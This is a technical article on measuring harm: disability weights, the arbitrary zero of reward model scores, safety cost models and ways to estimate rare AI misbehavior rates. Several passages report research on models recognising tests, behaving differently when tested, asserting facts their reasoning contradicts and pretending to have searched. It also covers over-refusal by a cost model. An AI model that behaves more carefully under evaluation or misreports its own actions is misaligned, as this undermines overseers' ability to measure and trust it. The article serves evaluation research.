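
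Duration can also affect judgments of severity. In *Beyond Harassment* (2026), people with disabilities rated harms they had experienced in social virtual reality. They gave lower ratings to mockery, which one participant described as "only affecting me for a short time", and higher ratings to harms that were hard to get over. This is a reasonable way to judge a whole experience, but an analyst who then multiplied the ratings by how long each harm lasted would count duration twice.

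In 2015, Salomon and colleagues tested the effect of duration by telling some people that both conditions in a pair would last for life and others that both would last a week. The two sets of scale values correlated at 0.98. This shows that people can compare conditions consistently when both last equally long, but duration may still affect their answers when it differs between the two. Researchers could test likelihood in the same way, by telling one group that the harms are common and another that the same harms are rare. A safer question would also say that both harms have already happened, to the same number of people.

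### A value judgment or a measurement?

Some people doubt that severity has a true scale. Mathers and Stevens mention a long debate about whether anyone can judge how much health a person has lost without deciding how much each part of health matters. A deaf person and a person with chronic pain have lost different things, and no instrument can show which loss is larger. On this view, blindness has no correct weight. The 1996 panel gave it a higher weight than the 2012 survey did because the two groups answered different questions, and a society has to decide which question it cares about.

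Measuring severity also requires choosing whose answers to count. Health professionals know many conditions but may not be representative. People who live with a condition know it best, but they may have adapted to it and can't easily compare it with others. Members of the public pay for health policy, but they often haven't experienced either of the conditions they are asked to compare. The same choice arises for AI harms. In *PluriHarms*, people who had experienced more abuse online rated prompts as more harmful, and more educated people rated them as less harmful.

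The case for trade-off questions is that policymakers can't avoid trading harms against each other. An agency that spends its budget on preventing blindness instead of depression has implicitly put a relative value on the two. Publishing a weight lets critics challenge it, and criticism of the weights for deafness and blindness led to revisions within three years. Disagreement between people is also limited. In *PluriHarms*, differences in background and psychology explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

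The first view is right about the zero and the unit. Better surveys could reduce the noise in trade-off answers, but they couldn't show that health is the right thing to measure or that death is the right thing to compare it with. The weights are still useful, because many decisions would be the same on any reasonable scale. If 1,000 times as many people have a mild infection as have a terminal illness, the infection is the larger total burden on all five scales in the Korean comparison. If only 20 times as many people have it, the terminal illness is the larger burden under the global weights but the smaller one on the four Korean scales. In that case, anyone choosing between the two should check how each scale was anchored before trusting any of the totals.

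## What do the scores of AI reward models say about absolute harm?

Developers use reward model scores to train chatbots and to pick the best of several answers. Using the scores to block dangerous answers is harder, because blocking requires an absolute judgment and scores based on pairwise judgments have an arbitrary zero. In reward models, the zero also differs from prompt to prompt, which doesn't happen on a single connected scale.

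### The training loss

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by adding an output that consists of one number, the score *r*(*x*, *y*) of answer *y* to prompt *x*. Training repeats four steps:

1. A judge sees two answers to the same prompt and prefers A to B.
2. The reward model scores both answers.
3. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between the scores into a predicted win probability for A.
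4. The training program adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability.

As a formula, with σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*),

loss = −log σ( *r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B) )

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the judge does prefer A and 1.31 if the judge prefers B, in which case training pushes B's score up and A's down.

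Adding 100 to every score would change none of this, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on this kind of training, notes for any constant. The constant can even differ between prompts. If *b*(*x*) is any number that depends only on the prompt, then

(*r*(*x*, A) + *b*(*x*)) − (*r*(*x*, B) + *b*(*x*)) = *r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the prompt's constant *b*(*x*) always cancels. A dataset with a million prompts therefore leaves a million constants undetermined. Because one network scores the answers to all the prompts, training still gives each prompt some constant, but nothing in the loss makes that constant reflect how harmful the answers are.

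### A separate zero for every prompt

Suppose judges always pick the less harmful answer, so that higher scores mean safer answers. Two answers to a question about mixing cleaning products score 2 and 0, and two answers to a question about birthday games score 1 and −1. The model predicts that the better answer in each pair will win 88% of the time. If we subtract 3 from both cleaning answers, they score −1 and −3, but the prediction is still 88% and the loss is the same. The better cleaning answer looked safer than both birthday answers before the change, and now it looks only as safe as the worse one.

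An output that scores 2 on one prompt is not necessarily safer than an output that scores 1 on another. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) includes this limit in its definition of a reward model, where higher scores mean preferable answers only among answers to the same prompt.

Developers could put the scores for different prompts on one scale by asking judges to compare answers across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to compare only answers to the same prompt. It also shows that if the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution, answers to different prompts differ more in score, on average, than answers to the same prompt, which makes the judges' choices more reliable. Such comparisons would leave one unknown constant instead of a million, but judges would have to decide whether a bad answer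 about cleaning products is worse than a bad answer about birthday games.

The missing zero doesn't matter when a system only has to pick the best of several answers. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is optimal for this purpose. But if all N answers to a request contain working instructions for a bomb, the system will return the least bad of them, even with a perfect ranking.

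### Scores that average zero

Developers have long shifted reward scores so that they average zero. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gave the scores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the original model's outputs, to keep the scale consistent during training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, shifted them so that answers written by people averaged zero. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) added a term to the loss that pulls scores toward zero, because the scores had fluctuated during training.

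These adjustments are sensible engineering, but they don't calibrate the scores. Subtracting one number from every score leaves the differences between prompts as arbitrary as before. A score of zero then means only that an answer's score matches the reference set's average, and any reference set can be made to average zero, even one in which half the answers are dangerous. Setting the variance to 1 makes the unit depend on how widely the scores of one system's outputs vary. If those outputs are all much alike, a gap of one unit is a small difference in quality.

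### Trade-offs between prompts

Data that record only which answer to each prompt is better have another limitation besides the missing constants. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training algorithm can always use such data to find the model its developer likes best.

Their proof uses two models that differ on just two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and model 2 writes the better poem. A developer who cares mostly about medicine prefers model 1, while one who cares mostly about poetry prefers model 2. Both agree on which medical answer and which poem is better, so they produce identical datasets. An algorithm given only the dataset has to return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the model they like less.

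Whitfill and Slocum also illustrate the problem with three prompts. Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is better by 99.6 overall.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that even when judgments are noisy, the Bradley–Terry model can't reliably infer the size of an improvement from how often judges agree. Judges would be nearly unanimous both about removing an obvious spelling mistake and about removing dangerous medical advice, so the model would treat the two as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets contain only one judgment per pair. This point is weaker because a reward model can pool judgments of similar pairs, though pooling doesn't help when judges are unanimous about all of them.

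Their remedy is to ask for amounts of money. A labeler picks the better answer and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. If that amount is *w*, the loss becomes

( *r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B) − *w* )²

Whitfill and Slocum prove that maximizing the resulting score always selects the preferred model if there is enough data and money measures value in the same way throughout.

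Five labelers made more than 25,000 such judgments and reported that stating an amount made each one only 6 to 10% slower. The study then compared direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, with a version that uses the amounts.

In the most direct experiment, labelers compared two models that differed on three prompts and said which they preferred overall. The version with amounts favored the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83%. In a simulation, the amounts raised the average reward by 50%, but the training data there contained the exact size of every improvement, which no human labeler could supply. With real labels and full training, the gains were smaller:

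| How often the model favored the better answer | Ordinary DPO | With amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as rated by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The pattern fits the theory, because the amounts moved effort from style to substance. But most of these figures are close to 50%, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error.

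Even perfect answers about money wouldn't give the scores an absolute zero, because the new loss also depends only on differences, so *b*(*x*) cancels as before. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two sets of scores rank all models identically exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant for each prompt. These constants don't affect the choice of model, since every model has to answer every prompt. But measuring absolute harm requires them, because a gap of $5 could separate a good answer from an excellent one or a dangerous answer from a deadly one.

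A developer could determine the constants by including an answer of known harm for every prompt. Refusals can't all be counted as zero harm, because refusing to tell someone what to do about an overdose isn't harmless. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each labeler's dollar amounts by that labeler's standard deviation to make the five labelers comparable, so the unit isn't quite dollars.

### Labels that place a zero

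Adding a yes-or-no label to each answer gives scores a common zero across prompts. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harmfulness. Labelers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked answers to the same prompt by harmfulness.

If *C* is the cost of an answer, and *s* is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, the loss for a pair in which A is more harmful is

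−log σ(*C*_A − *C*_B) − log σ(*s*_A *C*_A) − log σ(*s*_B *C*_B)

The first term is the usual one for pairwise comparisons. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. This applies the threshold method from survey research to every prompt at once.

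On held-out data from all three rounds of training, the cost model put 86% of answers on the correct side of zero and ordered 70% of pairs correctly. The share of the chatbot's answers that people labeled harmful fell from 53% to 2.5% over those rounds. This absolute figure comes from counting labels, not from the scores, and the researchers had designed many of the test prompts to provoke bad answers.

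Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, because *k* answers to a prompt have *k* labels but *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons. A safe answer might then score above zero just because it is slightly worse than other safe answers. But the loss above includes both labels again for every pair, so it has twice as many label terms as comparison terms. The labels and comparisons also needn't conflict, because a model can score all the safe answers below zero in whatever order the comparisons require.

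Their tests are more convincing. Pandit and colleagues trained a cost model on labels alone, using 2,500 examples. They then had both cost models and human experts judge answers to 1,000 prompts from the Safe RLHF chatbot:

| Cost model | Answers it marked safe | Experts agreed | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 91.5% |
| Labels only | 786 | 714 | 90.8% |

At least 714 of the answers were safe, so the older model marked at most 12% of them as safe. Its "safe" labels were just as reliable as the newer model's, which suggests that zero was far too strict a cutoff for this material. It scored one answer as unsafe even though the answer called social engineering "dangerous and unethical" and told the user not to attempt it. Pandit and colleagues think the model reacted to alarming words.

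The comparison gives the newer model an advantage, because Pandit and colleagues wrote the labeling rules and drew the prompts from their own dataset. But the older model also did badly on XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words. It scored 0.07 on the Safe RLHF chatbot's answers, compared with 0.91 for the newer model and 0.89 for human reviewers. The older model's zero was therefore badly misplaced in other datasets, even though it was right for 86% of answers in one.

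The two teams also disagree about whether comparisons are worth keeping. Dai and colleagues found that a plain safety classifier produced a much less harmless chatbot than the combined cost model did. Pandit and colleagues trained a chatbot with a classifier, and people preferred it to the Safe RLHF chatbot for harmlessness about 59% of the time. But they also changed the training method and the labels, so their result doesn't show that the comparisons made the Safe RLHF chatbot worse.

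A harm threshold of zero makes sense only if the training data determines what level of harm a score of zero represents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also treats answers with a cost above zero as harmful, but trains its cost model with the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons of harmfulness. Unless something else fixes the zero point, the threshold is arbitrary, and a high-confidence guarantee about costs is not a guarantee about harm.

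Another problem is that averaging costs lets safe answers offset harmful ones, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls safety compensation. Dai and colleagues required only that the average cost stay below a limit. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero even though one answer is very harmful.

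### Letting judges reject every answer

Scores can also get a zero point if judges are allowed to reject all the answers they see. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) treats rejection as an extra option with a score of zero. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the odds that a judge picks it instead of rejecting everything, so a positive score means the answer is acceptable more often than not.

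This zero also depends on the prompt, because people tolerate more mistakes in a poem than in a factual answer, and on how analysts handle the data. Suppose judges reject both answers half the time and pick each answer a quarter of the time. If an analyst discards rejections until they make up only 20% of the data, every score rises by about 1.4, and an answer with a true score of −1 looks acceptable. Rho and Lee mention one public dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference*, whose creators removed every pair that judges had marked as having no valid response.

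Rho and Lee tested their method on simulated judgments of film reviews. A small language model continued the reviews, and a sentiment classifier with added noise supplied the judgments, so "unacceptable" meant negative in tone, not harmful. When the system generated one answer per prompt, the reward model wrongly accepted 104 unacceptable answers. When it generated 32 and kept the highest-scoring one, that number rose to 210, although average quality improved. Scores contain errors, and the highest of 32 scores is often inflated by a large one.

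To fix this, they raise the cutoff as N grows, so that the best of N answers to a difficult prompt is no more likely to pass than a single answer was at a cutoff of zero. The cutoff was 0.26 for four answers and 0.75 for 32. Checking two batches of 16 answers in this way reduced the mistakes to 63 and lowered average quality only slightly. So even a well-placed zero can fail if a system applies it to answers it selected for their high scores.

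A threshold can also move over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, where users can vote that both answers are bad. It included only pairs of chatbots whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17%. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In Rho and Lee's model, such a rise would lower both chatbots' scores by about 0.5, although neither had changed.

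Over the same period in 2024, the stronger chatbot's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Chen and colleagues also found the rise in rejections when they followed the same voters over time, and it remained after they adjusted for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts. They can't tell whether people raised their standards or just noticed more flaws. Either way, the zero point differs between labels from different years.

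Chen and colleagues largely removed the drift by estimating each month's change from the votes on other chatbots and subtracting it from the votes on a given chatbot. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They suggest including fixed pairs of prompts and answers in every round of judging, and asking judges separately which answer they prefer and whether the answers are acceptable. The fixed pairs would keep the threshold for harm steady, but the threshold would have an absolute meaning only if the harm of those pairs were known.

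### Ratings as anchors

Numerical ratings can supply both a zero and a unit. The most detailed recent test, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), concerns the beauty of paintings rather than harm. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and color. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 and, after a two-day break, compared pairs of the same paintings.

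Zhao and colleagues found that the experts' rankings agreed more when derived from comparisons than from ratings, at 0.80 versus 0.70 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. The comparisons took 108 hours of the experts' time and the ratings only 7, but the comparisons still produced more agreement when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of judgments.

To put the comparisons on the 1-to-5 scale, they chose three to six anchor paintings for each quality in each category of painting. These were paintings with average ratings near 2, 3 or 4 on which the experts largely agreed. They then calculated scores in two ways:

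- **Anchored Elo** updates the scores after every comparison, as in chess. After each pass through the data, it moves the anchors 15% of the way back toward their target values.
- **Anchored Bradley–Terry** fits all the comparisons at once, allows for ties, and penalizes scores that put the anchors far from their targets.

In both cases, an S-shaped link function fitted to the anchors converts a score *q* into a rating of 1 + 4σ(*aq* + *b*). The table shows how closely the two methods agreed with and without anchors.

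| | Rank correlation | Average gap on the 1-to-5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods anchored | 0.995 | 0.16 |
| Neither method anchored | 0.999 | 0.28 |

Without anchors, the two methods ranked the paintings almost identically but gave them noticeably different ratings. Anchored and unanchored versions differed by as much as 0.52, again with nearly identical rankings.

These gaps measure how much the methods disagree with each other, not their error against a known truth. Sharing anchors makes the methods agree more than they otherwise would, as it did in the European nuclear exercise. Zhao and colleagues also tried several spacings for the anchor levels and adopted one under which the methods agreed well, so some of the agreement comes from that choice.

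Zhao and colleagues compared AI scores directly with human ratings. An AI model trained on its own majority votes between pairs of paintings ranked paintings better than the original model did, but its average rating was 4.27, compared with the experts' 3.06. Their own method had an average of 2.84 and a typical error of 0.91 points, compared with 1.32 for the majority-vote method. Zhao and colleagues' method did well partly because its formula stretches the scores of unlabeled paintings between the lowest and highest in the set. This tends to put the average near the middle of the scale, and these paintings happened to be average. A set of uniformly terrible paintings would get similar ratings, and a harm score built this way would indicate moderate harm for any set of outputs.

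### Calibrated to votes, labels or harm

When developers call a reward model calibrated, they may mean agreement with any of three things:

| Calibrated to | What 80% means | What someone has to record |
|---|---|---|
| votes | judges prefer this output to a particular other one 80% of the time | choices between pairs |
| safety labels | reviewers call 80% of such outputs unsafe | a label for each output |
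| harm | 80% of such outputs lead to a stated harm | what happened after each output |

The loss function trains a reward model to predict which of two outputs labelers will prefer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes its reward model as predicting the log odds that labelers will judge a summary to be the better one.

Analysts can test whether predicted win probabilities match human votes by comparing them with actual results on new pairs. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) does this for Bradley–Terry predictions on Chatbot Arena by fitting a straight line between the predicted and actual log odds. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close to even. With a slope of 1.5, for example, a chatbot with a predicted win probability of 70% would actually win 78% of the time. Multiplying all score differences by 1.5 would correct this, but the constant added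 to each prompt's scores would still be arbitrary.

Blocking unsafe outputs requires an extra calibration layer to turn scores into probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes. The simplest layer is the calibration equation with a logit link:

log odds of harm = *a* × score + *b*

An ordinary reward model's scores have a separate zero for each prompt, so the layer can misjudge which of two answers to different prompts is more harmful. If a dangerous answer about cleaning products scores 2 and a harmless answer about birthday games scores 1, any curve on which harm falls as the score rises gives the dangerous answer the lower probability of harm. More outcome data can't fix this while the curve depends on the score alone. The layer needs either scores with a common zero, such as a cost model's, or a separate *b* for each kind of prompt, which requires known outcomes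 for each kind.

Recent tests of reward model scores against absolute standards have used labels and ratings. Pandit and colleagues compared scores with experts' verdicts on whether an answer was safe, and Zhao and colleagues compared them with experts' ratings of paintings. Neither team recorded what happened to anyone afterward. Converting the probability that an answer is labeled unsafe into a probability of harm also requires knowing how often answers with that label lead to injury. If one in 10,000 does, and answers labeled safe never do, an output with a perfectly calibrated 80% chance of being labeled unsafe has a 0.008% chance of causing an injury.

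## Where could known-value items for AI behavior come from?

AI developers can measure some rates by giving a model a million requests and counting how often it misbehaves, then use those rates as anchors. Nuclear analysts couldn't measure operators' error rates this way, because they couldn't put them through the same emergency a million times. Counting a model's misbehavior works only for behaviors that turn up in the sample, however, and the behaviors that most need an estimate are usually too rare for that.

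### How many samples an anchor takes

If each output misbehaves with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent outputs contain no misbehavior is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a sample with no misbehavior gives a 95% upper confidence limit on *p* of about 3/*n*. After 3,000 outputs with no misbehavior, the true rate could still be one in 1,000.

An anchor needs a numerical value, and a sample with no events gives only an upper limit, so the sample must contain some events. A count of *k* rare events has a relative error of about 1/√*k*. For ten events that is 32%, and the 95% range runs from about half the measured rate to 1.8 times it. This error is similar to the scatter of the four anchors around the line in Comer and colleagues' example, so ten events is a reasonable minimum.

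| True rate | Outputs needed for about ten events | Chance of any event in a million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 million | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 million | 10% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 10 billion | 0.1% |

Finding no harm in a million outputs rules out harm rates above about 1 in 330,000, but it provides little evidence about whether the rate is 1 in 3 million or 1 in 3 billion.

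Someone also has to decide which outputs count as misbehavior. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and an AI grader wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000, a million outputs produce about 10 real cases and 100 false alarms. The choice of prompts also matters, because a million answers to ten prompts give precise rates for those ten but very little information about any others.

### Rates from real use

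The best anchors would come from ordinary conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used AI graders to look for 20 kinds of misbehavior in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. For GPT-5.4, the rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 replies (reasoning that mentioned being in a test) to 322 per 100,000 (stating something as fact when the model's reasoning indicated otherwise).

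These rates have a clear unit and come from real users, although the researchers left out business customers, conversations with attached files and people who had opted out of data sharing. The larger problem is that even the rarest of the 20 behaviors occurs about once in 45,000 replies, so an estimate for a one-in-10-million behavior would have to extend the line by more than two powers of ten. Errors measured in nuclear simulators would have the same drawback if used as anchors, because they are all at the common end of the scale.

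Rates also change from one model to the next. The table shows cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist content | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Hateful content | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The first figure for extremist content is about one case per million replies, so it probably rests on very few cases, and some of the later rise may be noise. But hateful content more than tripled and then halved within a few months. For the typical behavior, Williams and colleagues found more variation within one model's period of use than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions during that period. An anchor therefore needs a model version and a date. Judges are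 unlikely to notice such changes, so an analyst who pairs their answers with last year's rates may be calibrating judgments of one model with rates measured on another.

### Rates measured before release

Developers often want estimates for a model that nobody has used yet, so they use tests, but test prompts are usually much harder than ordinary ones. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21% of OpenAI's "challenging prompts" on harassment, which OpenAI had collected because they had caused failures before. In ordinary use, 0.06% of its replies contained harassment.

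Williams and colleagues tried to convert test results into rates of misbehavior in real use, with the same kind of equation that Comer and colleagues used for scale values. For each of nine behaviors, they fitted a straight line between the logarithms of the two rates in three earlier models, then used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. Seven predictions were within about a factor of two. The other two were far too low:

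- For help with nonviolent crime, the line gave 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 11.4. The earlier models had failed 8 to 16% of these tests and GPT-5.4 failed none, so the prediction lay well outside the range of the fitted points.
- For extremist content, the line gave 0.1 and the actual figure was 4.6. None of the earlier models had failed a single test, which left almost nothing to fit a slope to.

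A model may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work and classify each as coming from a test or a real user. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In two groups of tests for deceptive or rule-breaking behavior, the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use. If a model behaves more carefully when a situation looks like a test, anchor rates taken from such tests are too low, and the tests alone can't be used to measure by how much.

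Williams and colleagues' main proposal avoids much of this problem. They take real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Graders count misbehavior in these replies. Signs of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use, and most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

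That is accurate enough for a rough anchor, but there were exceptions. The simulation estimated that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to mismatches between the simulation and the live product. They suspect the main cause was a difference in how replies were generated, which they have since corrected. The simulation also wasn't clearly more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better mainly for behaviors whose rates had changed by at least half.

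Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations. Using WildChat instead, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Public data may still be good enough for anchors on ordinary chat, but Williams and colleagues didn't test whether this holds for models that carry out long tasks with tools.

### Extrapolating to rarer behavior

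Jones and colleagues try to estimate rates of behavior too rare to count directly by studying the riskiest prompts in a small test. They estimate the chance, even if tiny, that each prompt produces the behavior, and take the ten highest values. If *p* is the highest chance expected among *n* prompts, their method assumes that −log(−log *p*) rises linearly with log *n*. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies log *p* by the same fraction.

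Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing bomb instructions, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the chance has gone from −6 to −4, so each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by two-thirds. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should then have a logarithm of −2.67, which is a chance of 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 should have a logarithm of −1.78, or 1 in 60.

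When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for a warning but poor for an anchor, because errors in the lowest anchor carry over to the estimates for the rarest behaviors. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test, and they assumed that later prompts would resemble the earlier ones. Most of their experiments also measured the chance of one specific sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any harmful answer.

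Angell and colleagues estimate the rate of a rare harmful behavior by altering the model's internal activity so that the behavior becomes more common, then correcting for the change. If the altered model was N times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/N of a case. If N is 1,000 for every harmful answer, 50 harmful answers in 500 samples imply a rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. In their experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simply counting the original model's harmful answers.

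The method requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most leading systems. It can also miss harmful answers that the original model sometimes gives but the altered one almost never does. And it measures the rate for one prompt at a time, so an analyst still needs to know how often people send such prompts.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion by splitting a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. For example, if each of three steps has a 1 in 100 chance given the one before, the event has a probability of one in a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the results varied substantially with both the model and the distribution of prompts.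 So even a good estimate of a rare rate can serve as an anchor only for behaviors judged under the same conditions.

### Incident records and reference systems

Incident records document actual harm but omit the uses that went well. If a chatbot has a billion conversations in a year and the press reports 20 injuries, that suggests a rate of 1 in 50 million. But if only one injury in 100 gets reported, the rate is 1 in 500,000. The reported cases are probably also the most striking ones, as they were in the newspaper coverage of deaths. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overestimate the likelihood of a failure that was recently in the news. If judges have read about the incidents used as anchors, the anchors will seem more common than unpublicized behaviors with the same rate.

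Some benchmarks grade a system against other systems instead of against a recorded rate. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0 of a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. It measures the share of answers that break its rules when a system receives prompts written to provoke bad behavior. Most grades depend on the ratio of that share to the share for a reference system:

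| Grade | Share of rule-breaking answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% |
| Very Good | at most half the reference |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | from 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| Poor | at least 3 times the reference |

Every grade except the top one is relative to a reference that combines the two best-scoring small open models, and Ghosh and colleagues expect that reference to improve. If its share of unsafe responses fell from 4% to 1%, a system that stayed at 2% would drop from Very Good to Fair. The top grade has a fixed meaning, but it applies only to provocative single prompts. The percentages behind the grades would make better anchors than the grades, but graders' mistakes were the largest known source of error and could move a system by more than one grade.

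### From behavior to harm

All of these sources except incident records measure what a model does, not the harm that follows. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear and aerospace engineering that breaks the path from behavior to harm into steps. In a simple version, an assessor multiplies the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, the probability that someone misuses it, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. If these are 0.5, 0.01 and 0.01, the estimated probability of harm is 1 in 20,000.

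Most of the numbers come from human judgment. Assessors choose a likelihood band, each a factor of ten wide, and one of six severity bands, which run from at least one death to at least 500 million. Test results can inform the estimates for single steps. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence of how likely a user is to defeat the safeguards. Assessors in a team first make separate estimates, then discuss large differences and keep the highest estimate that remains. This deliberately guards against underestimates, but a calibrated method shouldn't err mostly in one direction.

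Wisakanto and colleagues give assessors familiar events as reference points for each band, much like Selvidge's scale of familiar risks. Several are in the wrong band. The chance of being dealt a straight flush in poker is about 1 in 70,000 and four of a kind about 1 in 4,000, but the table swaps their bands. It also lists rolling a double six three times in a row as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, when the chance is 1 in 46,656. An assessor who relied on that example would be wrong by a factor of about 47 or more. Experts who reviewed the framework suggested calibration exercises for assessors, and sampled AI behaviors would suit these exercises well.

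*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. If AI doubled all four, the expected damage would be 16 times as high. Tests of a model relate most directly to the chance of success. For one scenario, nine security experts estimated how each factor would change as AI systems scored higher on two hacking benchmarks. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

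An anchor for how often a model writes dangerous instructions can't calibrate judgments about how often people get hurt. Those judgments need anchors from injury records, and judgments of severity need their own, such as answers to trade-off questions.

### A design with held-out anchors

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a developer wants to know how often each of 30 behaviors occurs per conversation in ordinary use of one model version. In a million sampled conversations, eight of the behaviors occur at least ten times. The other 22 occur too rarely to give a usable rate, and many don't occur at all.

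Thirty judges who know the model well read descriptions of the behaviors two at a time and say which happens more often. They don't see any rates. The analyst turns their choices into scale values, fits the calibration equation to five of the measured behaviors, and uses it to predict the rates of the other three.

Comparing all 30 behaviors with each other takes 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. If judges compare the 22 unmeasured behaviors only with the eight measured ones, they need 22 × 8 = 176 pairs, plus 28 pairs among the eight, for a total of 204.

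| | All pairs | Only pairs with a measured behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs per judge | 435 | 204 |
| Time at 30 seconds a pair | 3.6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Comparisons for each unmeasured behavior | 29 | 8 |
| Triples that could reveal a loop | 4,060 | 672 |

The shorter version fits into the two hours that van Dorp allows for a session, but judges never compare two unmeasured behaviors directly. If the unmeasured behaviors are much rarer than most of the anchors, many of the 176 comparisons will also be unanimous. In that case, the developer could add some pairs of neighboring rare behaviors.

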